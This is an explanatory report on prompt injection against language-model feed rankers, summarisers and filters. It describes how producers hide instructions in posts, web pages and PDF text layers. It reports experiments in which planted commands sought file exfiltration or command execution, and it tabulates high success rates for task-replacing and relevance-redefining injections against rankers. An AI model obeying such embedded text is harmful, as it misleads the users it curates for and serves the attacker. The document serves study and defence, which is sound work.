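# Prompt injection against language-model recommenders and filters

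## Language models that choose what a person reads

Prompt injection is text placed in a language model's input that makes the model follow the text's author instead of the system's developer or user. Security researchers first reported the problem in 2022, in products built on large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. Recommenders and filters are especially exposed because nearly everything they take in comes from strangers who want an audience, such as sellers, publishers, advertisers and people posting on social media.

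A *curating agent* is a language-model system that selects, orders, summarises or hides content on a user's behalf. A *content producer* is anyone who writes the items the agent reads. A *ranker* is the component that orders items by fit, and a *filter* decides whether to show, hide or flag each item. One model can do both jobs.

### From a pile of posts to a feed

Suppose a woman asks for a daily digest of planning and transport news for her city, with nothing sponsored and no shouting. Software first gathers candidates by pulling posts from accounts she follows, running keyword searches, and finding posts whose numerical representations resemble those of things she liked before. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) reconstructs the 2023 version of the feed on X (formerly Twitter), which assembled roughly 1,500 candidates for each request, about half of them from accounts the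 user followed. Running a large model over millions of posts would cost too much, so a cheaper method usually makes the shortlist and the large model processes only that shortlist.

Next the software assembles the model's input from the developer's standing instructions (such as "rate each post from 0 to 10 for fit"), the woman's request, and the text of one or more candidate posts. The model receives all of this as one continuous run of text. Depending on the job, it outputs a score for each post, a ranking, a three-line summary, or a judgment that a post is an advertisement and should be removed. Ordinary code then sorts the posts by score, removes the rejected ones, and may drop some posts by an author who appears five times in a row.

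The woman sees only the result, not the hundreds of posts the model left out. When she gets a summary, she may never open the original. She therefore has little chance of noticing if the model makes a mistake.

### Learning from clicks, and reading the words

Most large feeds work differently. Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used*, a position paper in favour of recommenders built on language models, observe that any recommender has to represent the items, model the user and match one to the other. The big platforms do all three by tracking behaviour, inferring what a post is like from the people who interact with it and what a user is like from other users with similar clicks. *Recommended Selves* (2026), an essay on authenticity and algorithmic filtering, sets out the inference that if people with property x have engaged with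 content of type y, another person with property x is likely to do so too.

The arithmetic at the end is simple. In the version X publishes, a model estimates the probability that the user will take each of a number of actions on a post, and the post's score is a weighted sum:

score = Σ wᵢ × P(actionᵢ)

Likes and replies carry positive weights; blocks, mutes and reports carry negative ones. The weights matter a good deal, and X can change them at will. When it published its ranking weights in August 2026, the weight on a predicted reply fell from 13.5 to 5.0, according to *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*

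Behaviour is a poor guide to what people want to read. A team led by Ziv Epstein surveyed 715 X users about their values and compared the feed of accounts they followed with the "For You" feed that X's algorithm selected. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports that the algorithm was more likely to boost posts into "For You" if they were at odds with a user's values than if they were in line with them. People reply to posts that anger them, and the algorithm counts those replies as interest. Epstein's team has built a browser extension that re-ranks a feed by the values a user states.

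A language model offers a more general way to choose posts, since it can compare each one directly with a reader's written request. Outsiders can also build a recommender this way, because it doesn't need a log of everyone's clicks, which only the platforms have. Lazar and colleagues cite work in which written preference profiles performed about as well as matrix factorisation, a standard technique for predicting tastes from past behaviour.

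That change gives content producers a new way to influence the ranking. Suppose one candidate for the woman's digest is a puff piece about a block of flats, written by the company building it. A click-trained feed ranks the piece higher if people like her engage with it. The wording affects the ranking only through those readers, so the company has to write something people will tap on or fake the taps. When a language model ranks the feed, the company's wording is part of the model's input, so the piece can rise before anyone has seen it.

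One complaint about click-trained feeds is that good posts from unknown accounts rank low because they lack early engagement. A ranker that reads the posts can rank them higher, but it can also promote a bad post with no engagement if the text is written to influence it.

Conventional feeds already run classifiers over content to estimate, for instance, whether an item is clickbait or low-quality news, and spammers have reworded their messages for decades to get past such checks. These classifiers only turn words into a probability, whereas a language model also carries out requests written in ordinary prose, so a post can contain a request to the model that reads it.

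### A model inside the pipeline, or a model in charge of it

Lazar and colleagues distinguish two ways of building these systems. In what they call an *LM-assisted recommender*, the model is a service inside an otherwise conventional pipeline. Code passes it items to classify or to score for their match with the user, and code does everything else. In an *LM-agent recommender*, the model controls the process, including when to look for new items, when to use another tool, and when to revise its estimate of what the user wants.

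"Agent" here means, as in Lazar's *Frontier AI Ethics* (2024), a system in which a language model acts as the control centre, calling on other software, assessing the results and taking further steps without supervision. Each request to outside software is a *tool call*. An assisted system might compile the woman's digest by calling a model once for each of 300 posts and collecting a number each time. An agent might open the council's website, follow a link to a planning application, give up on a local paper that has gone behind a paywall, and note that she seems to care more about buses than housing.

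Either kind needs at least four modules, on Lazar and colleagues' account:

- a representation of the user's preferences, and of relevant social values, that people can inspect and correct;
- a structured record of what the user's feed has contained so far, so that the system can track things like variety and repetition;
- some process for generating candidates, whether inside a platform or by browsing the web;
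- a reasoning engine that combines the other modules and ranks the items.

A producer's text always reaches the reasoning engine, since the engine's purpose is to read it. In an agent that browses, the text also reaches the part that decides where to look next. It should not be able to reach the preference file or the feed record, but it can if the agent updates them after reading posts.

The architecture therefore limits the damage an injection can do. If the surrounding code accepts only a number between 0 and 10 from the model, a successful injection can only produce a wrong number. If the model can open pages, send messages and rewrite its notes on the user, an attacker can try to trigger any of those actions. Lazar and colleagues accept that no current system is immune, though they judge the threat "serious but not clearly worse than today's status quo".

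### What exists now: Attie, MySky and X

Public descriptions of these products tend to run ahead of what the software does, and exposure to injection depends on what the software does.

Attie is an app from Bluesky, a social network built on an open protocol that lets outsiders write their own feeds. Jay Graber, the company's chief innovation officer, announced Attie in March 2026. According to Tangermann (2026), in *Bluesky Users Respond With Overwhelming Disgust to Platform's New AI*, people can use it to build custom feeds from plain-language prompts, or even build an alternative to the Bluesky app. Toni Schneider, the interim chief executive, called Attie a new product and "not part of the Bluesky app". The reception was hostile, and one early reply asked how to block the app.

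Tangermann compares the process to "vibe coding", which means describing software and letting a model write it. Once written, the feed may run as ordinary code, with no model reading posts. Posters can attempt prompt injection through their posts only if the finished feed calls a model on each one.

MySky is also a feed on Bluesky, from a separate open-source project, and it had over 60,000 daily active users by September 2026. Jonathan Stray's announcement, AT Protocol's *MySky*, describes its stages: candidate generators, signals that score each post, a weighted combination of those signals, and a final reordering for variety. By default, the feed gives equal weight to predicted engagement and to how constructive a post is, meaning whether it shows reasoned argument, curiosity, respect and similar qualities. The second signal already depends on what the post's author wrote. A language-model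 scorer that takes a post and a prompt and returns a relevance score was "coming soon", and would let users describe their ideal feed in their own words. This is a standard LM-assisted design, and once it runs, the model will receive a stranger's post and the user's description in the same input.

X is by far the largest of the three and the easiest to misunderstand. In October 2025 its owner, Elon Musk, said X aimed to delete all heuristics (hand-written rules) from its recommendation system within four to six weeks. He said Grok, the language model of his company xAI, would "literally read every post and watch every video", over 100 million a day, and users would be able to adjust their feeds by asking it, according to Social Media Today. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) also quotes Musk as saying that a "lightweight version of Grok" would replace the algorithm.

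The code that X has published since then predicts engagement. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) counted 15 kinds of predicted action in the January 2026 release, from likes to reports. The documentation for the May update, xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026), calls the ranker a "Grok-based transformer". A transformer is the type of neural network that underlies nearly all current language models. X took the design from an early Grok and adapted it to predict what a user will do next from what that user did before. Bessi's *xAI - Recommendation System deep dive* (2026) examined the May code and found that the ranker does not use the content of posts. Its only inputs are sequences of past engagement and numbers derived from the identities of users, posts and authors.

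Published code is weaker evidence than observing the live system would be. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* pointed out in January that the release lacked the training data and the final model, which left Grok's role in the live feed unclear. Still, Musk's later remarks fit the code. In October 2026 he described new models that also predict behaviour, in this case how long people view a post and whether they read to the end. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) noted that X had not explained the rollout.

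X does read the content of posts elsewhere in its system. The May release included Grox, a separate service that detects spam, sorts posts into categories and checks them against platform policy. Bessi found that it writes labels for other parts of the system to use. In December 2026 Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a commentary on the latest code, reported that X now looks up labels from a Grok spam check for the top 200 candidate posts while it builds a feed. A post labeled as fishing for replies would get no credit for predicted replies, though Mick could not confirm that this last feature was switched on. The commentary is one user's reading of a large release, so it deserves some caution.

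X also has an "Explain this post" button, which prompts Grok to explain the post in a few short bullet points. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) reproduces the prompt template that X released.

Judging by the public code, if a post contains a sentence addressed to a language model, that sentence cannot reach X's ranker directly, but it can reach the explanation and probably the labels.

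### What a content producer controls, and what they may want

Security researchers begin with a threat model, a statement of what the attacker can and cannot do. In the usual threat model for curated content, the attacker is a content producer who controls only their own item. They cannot edit the user's request, the developer's instructions, or anyone else's item, and they cannot retrain the model. How much they know about the system varies. X and MySky publish their code, while the makers of many other systems publish very little.

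The pipeline also limits what an injection can do. An item has to make the shortlist before any model reads it, and even then it may be unable to affect how other items are scored. X's ranker blocks candidates from influencing one another, so a post's score does not depend on the other posts being ranked. The same is true of a language model that scores one post at a time. But if a model reads twenty posts together to rank them, the text of one post can affect how the model ranks the others.

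Within those limits, a producer might have several goals. The simplest is to promote an item, as when the builder of the flats wants the puff piece at the top of the woman's digest. Demoting a rival's item is harder for a producer who cannot change it. But raising one item in a ranking pushes others down, and where the model sees items side by side, a producer can try to disparage a rival's item in the text of its own.

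Getting an item past a filter takes less than getting it promoted. The woman asked for nothing sponsored, so the builder only needs the model to miss once that the piece is an advertisement. After that, it competes like any other post. Distorting a summary changes what she believes the item says without changing its rank, which matters most when she doesn't click through. The most ambitious aim is to make the agent stop curating and do something else the attacker wants, such as opening a page or passing on what it knows about her. This makes sense only against a system with tools or personal data.

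### Direct injection, indirect injection and their neighbours

Prompt injection is *direct* when the person using the system types it. In the early demonstrations, a developer had given a language model a fixed instruction, such as to translate whatever the user entered, and the user entered an instruction to do something else. The programmer Simon Willison popularised the term "prompt injection" in September 2022. It is based on an analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command.

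*Indirect* prompt injection, which Kai Greshake and colleagues described in 2023, arrives in content the model reads, such as a web page, a post or an email. In a direct injection the user works against the developer, while in an indirect one a third party uses a digest to work against the user, who did nothing but ask for it. Injection against curating agents is nearly always indirect.

An item's text can also sway a model without giving an instruction. A model may rank a product page full of confident claims above a more measured one, much as a human shopper might. *Preference manipulation* is the broader term for any text that leads a model to favour an item, with or without an instruction. It can be hard to distinguish from ordinary advertising.

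*Jailbreaking*, which is often confused with prompt injection, means getting a model past its own safeguards, typically so that it produces something its developer trained it to refuse. The user usually does it and wants the result. An injected request need not ask for anything forbidden. Ranking a post first is a normal action for a ranker, so training a model to refuse harmful requests does not by itself prevent this kind of injection. The techniques can overlap, since an attacker who wants an agent to do something dangerous may also have to defeat its safeguards.

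*Poisoning of training data* happens earlier than prompt injection, and its effects last longer. The attacker plants material in the data a model learns from, which changes the model's internal parameters for everyone who later uses it. A prompt injection leaves the parameters unchanged and affects the model only while the text is in its input, unless the system saves something from the encounter. Fake accounts that like and share posts on demand closely resemble poisoning, because click-trained recommenders learn from those likes. When a model reads the posts, a producer can address it directly in the text without using fake accounts.

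## Why a model obeys text it was only meant to read

Because a curating agent's model receives instructions and posts as one run of text, it has no separate channel for orders.

### One sequence of tokens

Software cuts text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, before the model processes it. The model takes the whole list of tokens and predicts a likely next one. It adds that token to the list and repeats this until the reply is complete. In the woman's digest, the scoring rule, her request and the building company's puff piece follow one another in a single list.

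Developers mark where each stretch of text begins. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes how this practice developed. Early users got answers from a text predictor by typing a script, with one line labelled for the user and the next for the assistant, so that the most likely continuation was a reply. Developers later replaced these labels with special markers that their own software inserts. They added markers for standing instructions, for the model's reasoning, and for *tool output*, meaning web pages, search results and anything else that outside software fetches.

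Someone posting on a social network normally can't insert a real role marker. But the markers are just tokens in the model's input, and nothing in the model's architecture prevents text under the tool marker from shaping the reply as a user's request would. The model has to learn in training to treat tool text and user requests differently.

Developers turn a text predictor into an assistant by rewarding it for following instructions, and much of that training makes it more likely to obey text it was only meant to read. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2024) traces part of the problem to this history, since a chatbot has to follow instructions that can occur anywhere in its input. Some users even want it to follow instructions in a document, such as a man who pastes in an email from his boss and asks for help with everything on her list. Developers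 now also train models to rank instructions by source, which helps, but the ranking is a learned tendency that the right text can overcome.

The weakness appeared in some of the first products. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, pointed out that developers were building prompts by joining strings together. He wanted a model interface with separate inputs for instructions and data. A reader replied that an OpenAI model already had separate fields for the two but still followed commands in the data field. Four days after naming the problem, Willison admitted in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to beat prompt injection reliably. By April 2023 he thought the interface he wanted would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, to build on existing architectures.

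Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect injection in *Not what you've signed up for*, where they compared processing retrieved text to running a stranger's code. The products they tested included the Bing Chat sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser, which could read whatever page the user had open. Instructions on the page affected the model even when the user couldn't see them. The possible harms they listed included false summaries of other people's documents, hidden sources and undisclosed advertisements, all of which are failures of curation. The 2023 products are out of date, but current curating agents take in text the same way.

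### Target task and injected task

Liu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses*, gave the attack a definition precise enough for counting successes. The user wants a *target task* done, which consists of an instruction sᵗ and some data xᵗ. The application joins them and passes them to the model f, so the user receives

f(sᵗ ⊕ xᵗ)

where ⊕ means joining two strings. The attacker wants the model to do an *injected task* with its own instruction sᵉ and its own data xᵉ. Since the attacker controls only their own item, the attack consists of replacing xᵗ with compromised data

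x̃ = A(xᵗ, sᵉ, xᵉ)

where A stands for whatever method combines the three. The attack succeeds if f(sᵗ ⊕ x̃) accomplishes the injected task instead of the target task. The *attack success rate* is the share of trials in which that happens.

Suppose sᵗ tells the model to score one post from 0 to 10 for fit with the woman's request, and xᵗ is the puff piece. She asked for nothing sponsored, so suppose also that f(sᵗ ⊕ xᵗ) = 2. The company chooses an injected task in which sᵉ asks the model to output a particular number and xᵉ is that number, 10. It then publishes x̃ in place of xᵗ. The attack works if f(sᵗ ⊕ x̃) = 10, and the surrounding code would not reject 10 as an invalid score.

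Successful injections are harder to count when the model scores text than when it translates it. An insult that was absent from the original shows that a translation has gone wrong, but a score of 10 might be deserved, so an experimenter needs the clean score for comparison. A rise from 2 to 7 would not count as a success under the definition, because the model did not output the requested number, yet it could lift the puff piece above most of the shortlist. For a ranker, the change in score, f(sᵗ ⊕ x̃) − f(sᵗ ⊕ xᵗ), or the resulting change in position is more useful.

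The definition also leaves out preference manipulation that works without an instruction. If superlatives alone raise the puff piece's score by five points, Liu and colleagues would not count that as prompt injection, even though the woman is just as badly off.

### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

SQL injection works when a website pastes a visitor's username into the middle of a database query. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL, the query language, can close the query early and add a command, such as one that deletes a table. Programmers solved this with *parameterised queries*, in which the program gives the database a command with a blank in it and supplies the username separately. The database then treats whatever fills the blank as a value, even if it looks like a command.

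This was the fix Willison had in mind when he asked for two slots. In December 2025 David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), called the comparison between prompt injection and SQL injection dangerous in a post titled *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. He warned that security staff who have spent years fixing SQL injection flaws tend to assume that prompt injection has an equivalent fix, and then design systems as though it were in place. According to Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025), the centre itself had suggested two years earlier that prompt injection might be the "SQL injection of the future".

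He argues that executing commands and storing values are different operations in a database, so engineers had a real distinction to enforce. A language model only predicts the next token from the text so far. Training it to favour the developer's instructions, or labelling the untrusted part of the input, is an attempt to add a distinction between instructions and data that the underlying technology lacks. He concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is.

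David C prefers to treat the model as a *confused deputy*, an older term for a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he considers a language model "inherently confusable". He therefore advises designers to limit what the model can do once fooled, and perhaps not to use one if they can't tolerate the remaining risk. One of his examples is a system that scores CVs for recruiters, where a candidate can get a better score by hiding text that asks for approval.

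This claim is hard to fault as a statement about guarantees, because nobody can point to a component of a standard language model that separates instructions from data the way a parameterised query does. But "only next token" is an incomplete description of what a trained model does with its input. A network can learn a distinction that nobody built into it, and researchers have tried to measure how well models learn this one.

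### How well models keep instructions and data apart

Zverev and colleagues start from an idealised model g with two arguments, one for instructions and one for data. Take a task s, some data d, and a harmless extra request q. An ideal model would carry out q when it stands among the instructions, and merely process it as text when it stands in the data. The *separation score* is the average difference between the two outputs:

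sep(g) = E[ D( g(s, q + d), g(s + q, d) ) ]

Here D measures how much two output distributions differ, and E averages over many combinations of task, data and request. A model that concatenated its two arguments would behave the same in both cases, so it would score zero.

Nobody can compute this directly, because the set of possible outputs is too large. The SEP dataset therefore uses 9,160 items, each with an extra request whose one-word answer is unlikely to appear otherwise. In one item, the task is to judge the sentiment of a passage about a failed product launch, and the passage ends by asking what a group of crows is called. If "murder" appears in the reply, the model has probably answered the question instead of just judging the sentiment. Among the items where the model gives the answer when the request is in the instructions, the practical score is the fraction where it doesn't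 give the answer when the request is in the data.

The paper tested nine models that are now old, and its results no longer describe current products. With no special precautions, separation scores ranged from 13.3% to 73.2%. The researchers also recorded *utility*, the share of extra requests that a model carried out when it was supposed to. Each cell in the table gives separation first and utility second, in per cent.

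| Model | No precautions | Best prompt template | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 20.8 / 83.3 | 95.3 / 96.6 | not tested |
| Llama-3 (8B) | 30.8 / 86.0 | 49.8 / 74.0 | 98.4 / 51.6 |
| Gemma-2B | 73.2 / 36.7 | 92.4 / 15.3 | 95.0 / 30.1 |
| Phi-3-mini | 13.3 / 84.8 | 30.8 / 86.2 | 97.0 / 69.2 |

Fine-tuning (further training on examples of the desired behaviour) sharply raised separation in all seven models that received it, but cut their average utility from 67.8% to 50.0%. A model can score well on separation by ignoring requests in general, and the small Gemma model seems to have led partly because it was bad at following them. GPT-4 avoided the trade-off between separation and utility with a better prompt, but it had helped to write the test items, and it still carried out hundreds of requests that it should not have. More capable models within a family tended to separate worse.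 Zverev and colleagues suspected that this was because weak models struggle to do two tasks at once, while strong ones do both.

Several models judged the sentiment correctly and then added the fact about crows. SEP counts this as a failure of separation, but the model still completed the target task, so the attack would not be a clean success under Liu and colleagues' definition. In a summary, the same behaviour would show the reader an extra sentence. A scorer that can output only one number couldn't give both answers, and SEP doesn't measure which one it would give.

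The researchers also note that the models had no true data slot, so the test used the user's message instead, and developers train models to respond to users. *SecOPD* (2026), a later paper on defences, warns that word matching can overstate how often a model obeyed, because the telltale word may appear inside another word or where the model quotes the request without following it.

Zverev and colleagues guessed that a real solution would require changes to the architecture. A follow-up paper, *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025), proposed a network that represents the same word differently depending on whether it arrives as instruction or as data. Standard models use one representation for both, so only the context can distinguish them.

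### Inside the network

A transformer passes its tokens through a stack of layers. After each layer, every token has a *hidden state*, a long list of numbers that the next layer takes as input. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a *probe*, on those numbers to detect some property of the input. If the probe works on inputs it wasn't trained on, the network has encoded the property in some form, though the network may not use it.

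Ye and colleagues wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of five role markers and trained probes to tell which marker surrounded a passage. Because the words were the same each time, the probes could learn only the effect of the marker. The team then took user messages from 200 real conversations and relabelled them as tool output. In four open models, the messages still registered as 76–88% user text and at most 20% tool output, so how the text sounded outweighed its label.

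The researchers then tested whether attacks succeed more often when a model registers the injected command more strongly as user text. They placed the same command, to send out a private file, in web pages that an agent had to summarise, and varied the framing around it across 212 templates. In 1,000 attempts, the success rate rose from 2% where the command registered least as user text to 70% where it registered most. The templates may differ in other ways that affect success, so the correlation is suggestive, though it held when the researchers compared only templates that claimed the same role. All four models had between 20 and 120 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

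In another of the team's tests, plain injected commands succeeded only 0–2% of the time against most models, but 26% of the time against one small model. Ye and colleagues interpret the low rates as a sign that the models recognize familiar attacks. If they are right, a new phrasing could succeed where an old one fails.

*Readable Before Actionable* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to show the opposite. The researchers gave two models the same small command, such as a sum, either as a task to carry out or as the content of a note to summarise. They varied the quotation marks independently, and in the hardest test they reversed the link between quotation marks and role. Their probes still distinguished instructions from data with an AUROC of about 0.92. AUROC is the chance that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.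 A classifier given only surface features, such as length and punctuation, scored 0.51.

The two results may be compatible. In Yu and colleagues' prompts, the user's sentence showed what the command was for, whereas Ye and colleagues made the marker conflict with the style of the text. A model could be good at using the user's sentence but poor at using the marker. An item in a feed usually comes with both a request to rank or summarise it and a marker, so it is hard to say how either result applies to feeds.

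But encoding the distinction isn't enough to change behaviour. Yu and colleagues overwrote the part of the hidden state that tracks role and checked which of two tools the model picked. The edit never changed the choice in layers 8 to 16 of their main model, but it changed 82–98% of choices in layers 18 to 22. Both tools served innocent requests (the weather and a calculation), so the test shows at what depth the model is sensitive to the edit but provides little evidence about how an attack works.

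Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, ran a similar procedure on attacks. When a model was complying with an injected instruction, they replaced its hidden state at the end of the prompt with the average from runs in which it had resisted. A probe could detect the attack from the first layer onward, but the replacement had little effect until well into the network. In the later layers it reversed compliance in 77–92% of cases. The evidence is weaker for curating agents. Most of the attacks were synthetic and typed directly to a mock customer-service assistant. On two more varied public collections, the reversal rate fell to about 12%. In the main test with instructions inside retrieved documents, it was 43.3%, and random noise of the same size reversed compliance equally often. A pilot using a cleaner comparison had a rate of 95.5%, on 44 cases. The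 researchers also found weaker effects in reasoning models and in agents that take many steps, so the systems people now deploy may have no single late decision point.

The broadest evidence comes from *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026). They tested whether a probe of a model's hidden states could detect an injection in the latest tool result before the model wrote anything. They used eight open models, ranging from 2 billion parameters to Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion. The best probes reached 0.934–0.979 AUROC on attacks, tasks and system instructions that were absent from their training. For two of the models, the researchers also used an automated attacker to rewrite injections until they worked. The probes detected these injections with AUROCs of 0.999 and 0.992, even though the models then followed them.

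Dong and colleagues call this a "knowledge–action gap". "Knowledge" may be too strong a word, since a probe finds a statistical trace that seems to stand for different things in different models. Two of the models already had this trace before they were trained as assistants, and that training evidently did not connect it reliably to what the models do. David C's account therefore needs a qualification. A trained model does encode something close to the distinction between instructions and data, but it doesn't always act on that distinction, so the distinction can't serve as a security boundary.

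It is still unclear why the connection fails. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) argues that a network which runs all its text through the same computation can't keep instructions and data separate all the way to its output. In Llama 3.1 8B, the measured distance between instruction text and user text peaked at layer 8 and then shrank. That is only one small model, and a narrow signal could survive even as the overall distance shrinks. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey, describes work on attention heads, the components that determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. In successful injections, certain heads shift from the original instruction to the injected text.

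### The page a person sees and the text a model receives

Injected text is often hidden from people, because an agent and a person may receive different versions of the same page. A browser applies styling that determines which words appear and where, but the software that prepares a page for a language model commonly extracts the words from the page's code and ignores the styling. Text that the browser never displays can therefore reach the model looking like any other paragraph. PDFs have a similar split between the drawn page and a layer of machine-readable text that lets people search and copy.

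In *Hidden prompts in web content*, Saxton (2026) tried this on the multi-agent system he runs at home. In September 2026 he put up a fake council page about bin collections and planted six instructions for AI readers, five invisible in a browser and one in a visible note. They included instructions to run a command, email his configuration files to an outside address, and tell him that the £52 subscription was free. His extraction software dropped two, but the other four, including the visible note, reached the model as ordinary page text.

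Saxton asked about the bins by three routes, one of them an agent that could write files and send email. All three gave the right price and collection days, listed the four instructions as untrusted text, and carried out none of them. Saxton checked for new files, tasks, messages and agents, and found none. The result gave him little comfort, because he saw the refusals as the model's behaviour rather than a control on what it could do.

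The arithmetic supports him, since a page that fooled his system 63% of the time would still produce three clean runs in a row about one time in twenty. The runs also used the same page and the same set of wordings, which the writer wasn't revising after each failure. The extraction finding is firmer because one run is enough to show that invisible text can get through, though another extractor might drop more or less. Not every message to an AI reader is hostile. Saxton came across a software vendor's documentation that told AI readers to fetch an index file first.

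A hidden request that resembles the user's task may be harder to refuse. In *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, Howard (2026) gave two AI assistants, Claude and Codex, an algebra quiz as a PDF and asked for a complete worked answer sheet. The printed quiz had five problems and an optional challenge. A second version looked identical on the page, but its text layer also contained a sixth problem, a quadratic equation, and requests for the model to identify itself, produce a cryptographic signature and repeat a phrase from *The Shining*.

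Neither assistant carried out those other requests, but both solved the sixth problem correctly. Claude noted that the problem was in the text layer but not on the printed page, and said it had included it for completeness. Codex said it treated embedded notes to AI as content, not as instructions, and then solved the problem. With the ordinary version of the quiz, neither added anything.

Whether this was a mistake is debatable. Howard had asked for the whole quiz, the file contained six problems, and the assistants disclosed what they had found, so a teacher might have been glad to have the extra answer. Howard objects that text no reader could see had added to the task. Someone reading a digest would have less chance to catch this, because a score or a three-line summary usually has no room to say where the words came from.

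Howard recorded one run for each assistant with each version, four answer sheets in all, and couldn't observe how either product processed the file. Even with a failure rate of only 22%, two failures in two runs would occur about one time in twenty. Howard says that no general failure rate can be inferred from his results.

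## Ranking systems overruled by instructions inside a document

Saxton and Howard each watched an assistant answer a question a few times. Search researchers have run thousands of trials on language models used as rankers, and several of those models put the attacker's document first nearly every time. How much a single document can change the ranking depends partly on how the system prompts its model to rank.

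### Four ways to rank

In *pointwise* ranking, the model judges one document at a time. *A Comparative Reproducibility Study of Jev and Leading Reranking Models* (Ebrahimi, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2026) describes an early version that asks the model whether a passage is relevant and uses the probability of "yes" as the score. Newer versions ask for a grade on a scale, such as 0 to 3, and define each grade in words. If the woman's digest works this way, the building company's puff piece can raise its own score but can't change the scores of other documents.

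Systems sometimes give up part of that isolation to save money. Jev is a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text. When Ebrahimi and colleagues used it for pointwise ranking, they put 20 passages in each request and asked a separate question about each one. The model had all 20 passages in its input while it answered, so an instruction in one of them could in principle affect the scores of the other 19.

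*Pairwise* ranking shows the model two documents and asks which is more relevant. It works well but needs many calls, since 100 candidates make 4,950 pairs. If the puff piece won all 99 of its comparisons, it would rank first, but the other posts would keep their order because the model never sees the puff piece when comparing two other posts.

In *listwise* ranking, the model receives many documents and writes out their full order. Models handle very long lists poorly, so systems often split them into overlapping windows. RankZephyr, one of the rankers Ebrahimi and colleagues tested, orders 20 passages and then moves the window along by ten. An injected instruction is in the input while the model ranks everything else in that window, so it can change the order of the other documents relative to each other. A document ranked first in one window is also included in the next.

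In *setwise* ranking, the model picks only the best document from a small set, and a sorting algorithm combines many such choices into a ranking. *SPD* (2026), a paper on faster reranking, describes setwise ranking as pairwise sorting extended to more than two documents per call. A document containing an injected instruction can influence the choice in every set it appears in, and each time the model picks it, the algorithm moves it into another set higher in the ranking.

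Current models do this work too. *Re³Rank* (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna as listwise rankers, giving them 50 passages at once.

### Replacing the task, or redefining relevance

*The Ranking Blind Spot* (Qian, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested two kinds of injected instruction. *Decision objective hijacking* replaces the ranking task with another whose answer is the attacker's document. *Decision criteria hijacking* keeps the task but redefines relevance so that the attacker's document counts as the most relevant. Neither requires access to the model's internals, but the first must fit the ranker's answer format, so the attacker must know something about the system.

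Both attacks worked very well on the models of the time. When the injected instructions redefined relevance, GPT-4.1-mini reversed its preference in all 4,096 pairwise trials on one test collection.

*The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from a group at the University of Queensland, repeated and extended the experiments. The group ran up to 4,096 trials for each combination of model, format, instruction and collection. They began with the 2019 and 2020 Deep Learning collections from TREC, a long-running evaluation programme for search. These collections contain web queries and passages that human assessors have graded for relevance.

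In each trial, the researchers first drew a pair of documents with different grades, or a set of four for the setwise and listwise formats, and shuffled them. They then ran the ranker without an attack and noted its choice. Finally, they added the instruction to a document that the ranker had not chosen and ran the ranker again. The attack succeeded if the ranker now picked that document or, in the listwise format, put it first.

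The table gives success rates on the 2019 collection, rounded to whole percentages. In each cell, the first figure is for the instruction that replaces the task and the second is for the one that redefines relevance. The number in most model names is the size in billions of parameters.

| Model | Pairwise | Setwise | Listwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 100 / 75 | 76 / 37 | 28 / 2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100 / 3 | 73 / 71 | 30 / 18 |
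| Qwen3-8B | 96 / 8 | 87 / 84 | 22 / 38 |
| Qwen3-14B | 90 / 98 | 89 / 97 | 43 / 97 |
| Qwen3-32B | 96 / 95 | 90 / 96 | 55 / 97 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 90 / 84 | 94 / 84 | 62 / 70 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 16 / 4 | 8 / 0 | 7 / 17 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 61 / 38 | 56 / 39 | 6 / 30 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 96 / 92 | 94 / 89 | 55 / 92 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 99 / 71 | 95 / 91 | 93 / 99 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 55 / 100 |
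| GPT-4.1-mini | 99 / 100 | 98 / 100 | 40 / 100 |
| Flan-T5-Large (0.8B) | 4 / 6 | 7 / 7 | no valid output |
| Flan-T5-XL (3B) | 4 / 3 | 6 / 5 | no valid output |

The first listwise figures above need some care because they come from a corrected prompt. Yin and colleagues found that an error in the original task-replacing prompt for that format made the models produce invalid output, so they consulted the original researchers and used a corrected version. This version no longer matched the prompt used in the other two formats, so they left the task-replacing prompt in the listwise format out of their later comparisons.

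Even the corrected version often made the ranker return an invalid list instead of the ranking the attacker wanted. Only 2,919 of Llama-3.3-70B's attacked lists counted as valid, and the 55% is calculated from those alone. If the software discards an invalid list and keeps the previous order, the attacker gains nothing, but the reader still gets a worse digest.

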